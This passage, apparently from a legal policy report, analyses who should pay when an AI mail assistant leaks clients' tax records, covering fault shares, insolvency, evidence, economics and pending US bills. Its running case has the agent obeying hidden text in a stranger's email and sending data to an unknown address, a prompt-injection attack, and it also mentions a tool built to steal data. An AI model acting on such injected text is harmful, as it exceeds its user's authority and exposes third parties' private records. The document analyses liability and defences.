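A stolen payment has a fixed value, so a bank that returns £500 has replaced what the customer lost. Compensation can't make leaked records secret again, and the loss from a leak is harder to value. The $200 per client in the running case is a simplification, because one client might lose nothing while another might lose far more to identity theft two years later.

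A bank can also try to recall a payment, though this often fails. Gan warns that scammers may move money through many accounts before a bank can act, and Powis Parker's money was gone by the time anyone asked for a reversal. But reporting the fraud early gives the bank a chance to recover the money. By contrast, asking the stranger's email company to delete the message achieves very little once the stranger has copied the tax records.

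The UK's split also depends on a bank at each end. The receiving bank opened the account the fraudster used, can watch for suspicious deposits and may be able to freeze the money. In an email leak, the company hosting the stranger's mailbox has much less reason to notice an incoming message, and no comparable rule makes it share the loss. The developer and provider are both on the sending side, so dividing the loss equally between them would need a different justification.

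### How shares turn into payments

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. American courts commonly consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to set a "just and equitable" share based on each party's responsibility for the damage.

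Suppose a court finds the firm 20% responsible for giving the assistant too much access, the developer 50% for omitting the recipient check, and the provider 30% for inadequate detection. Their shares of a $400,000 loss would be $80,000, $200,000 and $120,000. These invented figures assume that all three are liable to the clients, which is far from certain. If the provider owed the clients no duty, the firm and developer would normally divide the whole loss in the ratio 20 to 50, or about $114,000 and $286,000.

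How much the clients can recover then depends on how the law treats a party that can't pay. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole $400,000 from any one of the three or from any combination of them. Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. Suppose the developer has just $60,000, leaving $140,000 of its share unpaid, and the other two can pay whatever they owe.

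| Rule | Firm bears | Developer bears | Provider bears | Clients collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $80,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $260,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall shared by fault | $136,000 | $60,000 | $204,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several, provider bears the shortfall | $80,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several, firm bears the shortfall | $220,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 |

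With several-only liability, each client receives $130 of the $200 they lost. With joint and several liability, each receives the full $200, and the firm and provider absorb the shortfall. Some courts divide the shortfall between those two in proportion to their fault, here 20 to 30. Others leave it with whichever party the clients chose to collect from. That would often be the provider, which could end up paying 65% of the loss despite being 30% at fault. This is the usual objection to joint and several liability, and the usual answer is that somebody has to bear the shortfall and the clients were not at fault.

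Under English law, parties liable for the same damage are generally jointly and severally liable. American states vary. California keeps the rule for financial losses but not for distress, and Florida has largely abolished it. Texas normally applies it only to a party more than 50% responsible, which none of the three would be.

Some states also let a jury assign fault to a criminal who is not in court, here the stranger. If the jury assigned the stranger 50% and halved the other shares, the clients would collect $160,000 under several-only liability: $40,000 from the firm, $60,000 from the developer and $60,000 from the provider. But under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a party whose fault was failing to protect the victim from that specific crime is also liable for the criminal's share.

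### Contribution and a contractual cap

A party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. Suppose the developer has good insurance and the clients collect the full $400,000 from it. The developer can then claim $80,000 from the firm and $120,000 from the provider, leaving it to pay its own $200,000 share.

If a contract caps the provider's liability to the developer at $50,000, and the cap covers contribution claims, the developer recovers only $130,000 and bears $270,000, or 67.5% of the loss, although it was 50% at fault. Whether a general cap covers contribution claims depends on its wording. In England, the 1978 Act leaves in place contract terms that limit contribution.

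Because the cap does not bind the clients, the division of the loss depends on whom they pursue. If they had collected $120,000 directly from the provider, the developer would have avoided the extra $70,000, unless the provider recovered its payment under the developer's indemnity.

A settlement can change the division again. Suppose the provider settles with the clients for $50,000. Some states subtract that amount from the total, so the other two owe $350,000. Other states subtract the provider's 30% share, so the other two owe $280,000 and the clients receive at most $330,000.

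### The firm's claim for its own loss

The firm will also have losses of its own, such as the cost of investigating the leak and the income lost when clients leave. Suppose these come to $100,000. The firm's fault reduces how much of this the firm can recover, although it did not reduce what the clients could recover, because they were not responsible for the firm's decisions.

If the firm were 20% at fault for a $100,000 loss, it would recover $80,000 under comparative fault, with $50,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the provider. Most American states refuse any recovery once a claimant's fault reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds 50%. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply contributory negligence, under which even slight fault can defeat the whole claim. In England, contributory negligence reduces damages instead.

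These rules apply most clearly to negligence, and the firm may have to sue in contract because its losses are purely financial. Many American courts do not reduce contract damages for the claimant's carelessness. English courts can reduce them when the defendant broke a contractual duty of care that also exists in negligence, but not when it broke a strict promise. If the developer had promised that the assistant would never write to a new address without confirmation, a court might not reduce the firm's damages at all for giving the assistant broad permissions. Any liability cap the firm had accepted would still apply.

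### Changing one fact at a time

The shares in this table are also invented, and each row changes the starting case in only one way.

| Changed fact | Firm | Developer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| The firm switched off approvals | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The provider promised resistance to injection | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| One company made the model and the agent | 20% | 80% combined | – |
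| The firm ran free open-source software | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| The developer included a malicious tool | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose the developer had supplied the assistant with approval required for emails to new addresses, and the firm turned that requirement off. The firm's share of the fault would rise and the developer's would fall, because the firm removed a safeguard that might have stopped the message. If the firm bore 45% of the fault, it would recover $55,000 of its $100,000 loss. In many states, it would recover nothing if its share were slightly larger.

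How far the shares move depends on what the firm knew. Yao would count an informed and specific choice against the user, but would not treat a general switch to autonomous mode as permission for every serious act. *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) reports that a Singapore tribunal drew a similar distinction in the case of a person who lost S$3,456 to phishing. The tribunal found that sharing card details or a one-time password in a scam was not gross negligence, but ignoring repeated warnings was. By the same reasoning, a firm that switched off approvals after several alerts about strange recipients would deserve a larger share of the loss than one that changed a poorly explained setting once.

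A provider's promise that its model would resist injection shifts fault toward the provider, especially if the developer left out other protections because it relied on the promise. This can also help the clients: if the developer still has only $60,000, under several-only liability they now recover $320,000 instead of $260,000, because more of the loss falls on a company that can pay. A published test result differs from a promise because a developer that read that a model resists 99.8% of attacks also learned that it sometimes fails, which makes the missing recipient check harder to excuse.

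When one company makes both the model and the agent, its combined share may stay near 80%, but it can no longer blame a separate supplier. The clients would not have to prove whether the model or the surrounding software was more at fault. The company's share would also exceed Texas's 50% threshold, so the clients could collect all their damages from it. There would be no contribution claim or liability cap between developer and provider to resolve.

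If the agent is free open-source software, most of the developer's share moves to the firm. The firm chose the program, connected it to the mailbox and decided what it could do, so it did much of what a commercial developer would have done. The volunteers who wrote the code usually disclaim liability in the licence and have no relationship with the clients. They could still bear some fault if, for example, they knowingly hid a serious flaw. If the firm also downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, much of the provider's 30% would probably move to the firm. A company that sold the software with paid support would be more like an ordinary developer.

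The last row concerns a connector or other tool whose maker designed it to steal data. The maker is the main wrongdoer, so the table divides only the remaining liability among the other three. Whoever chose the tool bears most of it. Gabison and Xian discuss a principal's liability for negligent selection, and the same reasoning fits the choice of a tool. If the firm had installed the tool from a public catalogue against the developer's advice, the firm would bear the largest share. The provider's share falls more if the model made a normal request and the tool secretly copied the result than if the model obeyed an injection in the tool's description.

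### Who holds the proof

A party can have poor security and still pay nothing if nobody can prove that it contributed to the loss. In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), Smyrna had mailed two cheques totalling $267,658.50 to an impostor posing as its supplier, Schultz. Schultz used a Yahoo account with shared passwords, which the trial court considered unsafe for a business. But forged emails had come from genuine addresses at both companies, and nobody could establish who had been hacked. Smyrna had clearly failed to phone Schultz before accepting a new payee in a new state, so it bore 100% of the loss.

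The accountancy firm could be in Smyrna's position. Its broad permissions are easy to prove from the mailbox settings, while evidence of the developer's and provider's mistakes is mostly on their servers.

The firm's own mailbox should contain the stranger's original email, including the hidden text, and the outgoing message with the tax records attached. The firm needs to preserve both before anyone deletes the suspicious email as a precaution. The two emails prove that the leak happened, but they don't show why the assistant sent the records.

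The developer probably holds the most useful evidence: the full prompt sent to the model at each step, the model's replies and the resulting tool calls. The full prompt would show that the stranger's text came immediately before the search. Without it, a log of the firm's request and the tool calls would make it look as though the assistant had leaked the records on its own. The developer should also have a dated history of permissions and approval settings, which would show whether the firm switched off a safeguard or never had one. If data left through a web request from the developer's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the developer may also have the only record of where it went.

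The provider can show which version of the model answered and whether any detection system was running or raised an alert. Experts who want to replay the attack need that exact version, because the same email may not work on a later model. The provider may have retired that version by the time a case reaches court, and it may routinely delete API records long before then. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they usually don't penalise routine deletion before that point. The firm should therefore ask both suppliers in writing to preserve their records as soon as it discovers the leak.

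Yao proposes that whoever controls the logging should keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. A court could then check whether a chain of steps connects the user's goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the running case, the assistant had permission to send mail but did not ask for confirmation, which would support assigning the developer a large share of the loss. The log is weaker evidence about the provider, because it doesn't show whether a better model would have ignored the stranger's text.

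If its records were poor, the developer could face more than an adverse inference, because Yao would also treat them as evidence of defective design and might shift the burden of proof. But full logs would contain copies of the clients' tax records, so the developer would have to secure the logs and limit how long it kept them.

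## Which liability rule would work best?

A liability rule affects what businesses do before a leak as well as who pays after one. An article in Lawfare argues that the prospect of a court judgment or an expensive settlement can push AI companies towards safer practices. By that standard, the best rule for the accountancy firm's leak would probably let the clients claim first from the developer, require the developer to carry insurance, and let the developer recover part of the money from a careless firm or provider. That conclusion depends on several facts that nobody has measured well.

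### The cheapest way to avoid a leak

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply should bear it. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

The table applies this test to the invented figures from the negligence example, in which approval costs the firm $250 a year and a limit on recipients costs the developer $500. Each total is the cost of the precautions plus the expected loss that remains. Both columns of totals assume that the limit stops 80% of leaks. The middle column assumes that people who review messages also stop 80%, while the last column assumes they stop 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment.

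| Precaution | Yearly total if reviewers stop 80% | Yearly total if reviewers stop 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Firm's approval | $650 | $1,978 |
| Developer's limit | $900 | $900 |
| Both | $830 | $1,096 |

The firm can avoid the leak at the lowest cost if reviewers are attentive, but the developer can if reviewers approve requests without checking them. The developer's limit alone works best when approval stops less than 62.5% of leaks, and approval alone works best when it stops more than about 69%. Using both is worthwhile only between those two rates.

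The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that finding the cheapest avoider is not enough, partly because several parties may need to take care. If the developer always paid the full $400,000, a firm that skipped approval would save $250 a year and could leave the developer with $1,600 more in expected losses. The usual remedy is to reduce the developer's final share of the loss when the firm was careless. Compensating the clients in full doesn't raise this problem, because they could do almost nothing to prevent the leak.

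Liability also deters less when the developer can't pay for the full loss. A developer with only $60,000 cannot lose more than that, so with a 0.5% yearly risk it expects to pay $300 a year per customer. The limit would save it only $240 of that, so it would not spend $500 on the limit, even though the limit prevents $1,600 of loss. Under strict liability, the developer would need at least $125,000 at stake before the limit was worth buying. Under negligence, $100,000 would be enough, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the leaks that remain. Compulsory insurance could solve this problem if insurers charged less to developers that added the limit.

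Liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. Suppose the limit is in place, approval is impractical, and $400 a year of expected loss remains. If an assistant benefits a small firm by $300 a year more than its price, the expected loss exceeds the firm's net gain. Under negligence the firm would probably still buy the assistant, because nobody was careless and the clients would bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would have to raise the price by about $400 a year, and the firm would not buy it.

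### Making one party pay

Those who would make the user or deployer pay point out that the firm chose to connect a mailbox containing 2,000 clients' tax records, and that only the firm knew what was in it. OpenAI's standard terms already make users responsible for their agents' actions. The law firm Baker Botts suggests that organisations treat deploying an agent as seriously as hiring an employee with signing authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, adds in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted.

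A firm that uses an agent can supervise it only as far as the product allows. Gabison and Xian note that monitoring requires a design that lets people see and understand what the agent is doing, which the firm can't add itself. Kolt doubts that monitoring can work at all when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and come faster than people can follow. These objections are strong against a rule that makes the firm pay for everything, but weaker where the firm gave the agent permissions it didn't need.

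The case for holding the developer liable is that it put private data, strangers' text and an outbound channel into one product, and it can write one recipient check for all its customers. Yao would hold developers strictly liable when an agent pursues an aim its user never endorsed. Christina Lee reaches a related conclusion from agency law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent in ways its user may never see. However, existing agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

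Gabison and Xian explain that companies that supply AI resist such a rule because they can't anticipate how customers will use the AI, and so can't estimate the risk. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, they suggest that contracts may be the best way to divide liability once legislators and courts have settled who is responsible by default. Contracts work better for large businesses than for anyone else in the running case. The clients have no contract with the developer or the provider, and a small firm that can only accept standard terms has no say in how liability is divided. The argument about unforeseen uses is weak for a mail assistant, because its developer knows it will read strangers' messages.

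The remaining candidate for liability is the model provider. It knows the weakness best, only it can retrain a closed model, and it can spread the cost of leaks over every developer that pays for its API. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a template for a state bill that would treat the most advanced models as products and their makers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that shift these companies' liability onto other businesses.

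If the provider paid for every leak, though, a developer could save $500 by leaving out the recipient check, and the provider would bear the loss. The Institute's bill partly addresses this by allowing providers, distributors and deployers to be held jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. Shared liability under which the provider can always be sued is easier to defend than making the provider solely liable.

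### Stated duties and compensation funds

The Frontier Model Forum prefers to give each party its own responsibilities. In a brief that uses an example almost identical to the accountancy firm's leak, it says model companies should anticipate likely uses and keep working on defences against injection. Companies that serve agents to users, which the Forum calls deployers, should restrict access, monitor for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant.

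For the email case, the Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. It also recommends controls outside the model's reasoning that text in the prompt cannot override, and advises against relying on detection alone. This advice supports the clients' argument that the software company should have added a recipient check. But the brief is security guidance and does not assign losses. It describes toolmakers but gives them no specific duty, and the Forum's members have an interest in spreading responsibility widely.

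Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is closer to a legal rule. It would require four features:

- confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that affects other people or can't be undone
- clear information about how certain a recommendation is and where it came from
- checks during a task that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident logs

A judge could see whether a product had these features without studying the model. Yao observes that programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval at technically risky steps, like running a command, but other boundaries matter legally, such as spending money or harming a third party. Sending 2,000 tax records to an unknown address crosses one of those. Yao also argues that a single permission request at setup offers little protection when the agent then runs for months.

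Companies given a list of duties may meet the list and do nothing more. In a commentary on Californian regulation, the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI companies should ask how to make their systems safe, not "what boxes they have to check". A list can also leave victims without compensation. If all three businesses had done what the list required and the email still got through, the clients would bear the $400,000 loss, as some phishing victims do under Singapore's framework.

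A fund or compulsory insurance would avoid that result by paying the clients first and settling fault later, if at all. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and a fund for damage that no policy covered. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and the United States pays for certain vaccine injuries from a tax on each dose. Under the invented figures, a levy of $400 a year per firm, or 20 cents per client, would cover the expected loss that remains after the developer adds its limit.

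A flat levy would give nobody a reason to be careful, because a developer with no recipient check would pay the same as one with a check. The levy would have to vary with the design of the assistant and perhaps the model behind it. A fund would also need large reserves, because many leaks may happen at once. If one email worked against 1% of 10,000 similar firms, the clients' losses would come to $40 million. Insurers have handled few claims involving prompt injection, and some have added exclusions for generative AI instead of pricing the risk. Compulsory cover may therefore be expensive at first, or hard to find.

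### The facts behind the disagreement

People who favour provider liability usually assume that spending on training and detection will make models safer. So far it has, and the wide gap between the best and worst models suggests that liability could push some providers to do much more. But no model resists every attack, and the Frontier Model Forum describes research on resistance as still maturing. Making the provider pay for leaks that even the best model lets through works as insurance but does little to prevent them.

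The case for user liability depends on whether people can oversee their agents. The 13.6% figure suggests that they often can't, and the Forum acknowledges that people who passively click through approvals may create only "the illusion of oversight". But that figure comes from programming commands, and no published test seems to have measured how well people review rare, clearly presented requests to send email. Such a test would be worth doing because it would show which column of the table above is closer to the truth.

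Opponents of strict liability warn that small developers and open-source authors would withdraw. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete. Developers also create benefits they can't charge for, so making them pay for all the harm could drive out a product that is useful overall. Volunteers are the extreme case, since they earn no income from their work to buy insurance with.

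The best evidence that liability can drive suppliers out of a market comes from medical implants. After patients sued DuPont over the Teflon in their jaw implants, several large suppliers stopped or restricted polymer sales to implant makers, even though DuPont generally won in court. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that inventions in implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Congress protected the suppliers by statute in 1998. Implants were a tiny market for DuPont, so leaving cost it little. Agents are central to what model providers sell, so these companies would be more likely to raise prices or restrict risky uses than to leave. Small developers have more to fear because they depend on those providers.

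The last dispute is over whether victims can prove fault. The most useful logs are on the developer's and provider's servers, so clients who have to prove carelessness will often lose for lack of evidence. Strict liability avoids part of this problem. Shifting the burden of proof avoids more of it, at less cost to careful companies, provided they kept good records. According to The Regulatory Review, Maarten Herbosch is less worried about proof. He argues that AI needs only targeted changes to tort law, and that medical malpractice cases already deal with similar problems of causation. However, a hospital patient usually knows which hospital to sue and can ask for the records, while the accountancy firm's clients may not even know which model the assistant used.

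These points favour holding the developer liable first. Its recipient check works even if the model is tricked and nobody reads the approval requests. The main weakness is that a small developer may be unable to pay or may leave the market, so insurance is especially important under this rule.

### What pending proposals would change

None of the federal bills below is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

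The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would help the clients most. It covers AI systems generally, not just the most advanced models. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury" and emotional distress, which would remove the main obstacle to a product liability claim over leaked records. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even to people it had no contract with. Claimants alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. This requirement may not apply to strict liability, because the bill ties it to the provision on carelessness.

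The accountancy firm is a deployer under the bill, so it would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. But if the developer were insolvent, the firm could be held liable in its place. If the developer had only $60,000, the firm could therefore owe the clients the full $400,000, and its right to reimbursement would be worth very little. This protects the clients at the expense of small businesses that buy from small suppliers.

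The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. The software company might count as a deployer of the provider's model, since it operates that model for its customers. If so, it could challenge the $20,000 cap in its API contract. The bill's definition of a developer has no exception for free open-source software, unlike the EU's product liability directive. Although the bill refers to harm to businesses, it gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, so the firm might be unable to sue under it for its own losses. Durbin leaves the Senate in January, so a new version would need another lead sponsor alongside Hawley.

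Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the newer, narrower SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations. States could adopt stronger protections. The discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

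In this bill, "developers" means companies like the model provider in the running case. The clients are third parties, and nobody at the provider intended to send out the clients' records. If the final text covers models running inside other companies' products, it could give the clients a direct claim against the business most able to pay. The bill probably wouldn't cover the small company that built the assistant, even though that company left out the recipient check. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

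Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which addresses liability more directly, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. How much it would help the clients depends on whether it covers purely financial loss and whom it counts as a developer.

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would change little, although it sounds the most relevant. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier to switch between online services (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, discussion draft, 2026). Large platforms would have to admit agents that users had authorised. In return, an agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable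 harm to the user and keep real-time records (Office of Senator Mark Warner, summary, 2026).

An assistant that sent out tax records when asked for a summary would break at least one of those duties. But the duties protect the user, here the accounting firm, and not the people whose data is in the mailbox. The bill also focuses on consumers' agents on large platforms, so it may not cover an accountant's mail assistant. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves questions about prompt injection open and does not allocate losses when an agent acts without authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties through penalties. The records would still be useful to anyone suing under another law.

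Some proposals would reduce liability in exchange for disclosure. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier model developers who published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. It applies only to disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, so it would not affect this leak. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is closer to the running case. If AI developers publish enough about how their products work and where they fail, it would shield them from civil claims over errors when licensed professionals use those products to serve clients. An accountant would plausibly count as such a professional. The firm could then become the main defendant, though it had the least ability to change the assistant.

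The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill for states would define a frontier AI model as a product. It would rely on each state's existing product liability law, which normally excludes purely financial loss, so the clients might gain little. The Institute's other model bill would impose strict liability without proof of a defect. According to its summary, it would also ban forced arbitration and allow six years to sue after discovering an injury. But it covers only catastrophic harm, and a leak from one accountant's mailbox would almost certainly be too small to qualify.

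The withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive has led to calls for a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. The product liability directive does not help people whose data has leaked. A replacement could help them if it were as open to different kinds of damage as the old proposal was.

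The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI could influence courts without new legislation. What matters most for the accountancy firm's clients is whether the project covers purely financial loss. If its principles cover only physical injury and property damage, they could clarify when an AI system is defective without changing the law on leaked tax records.
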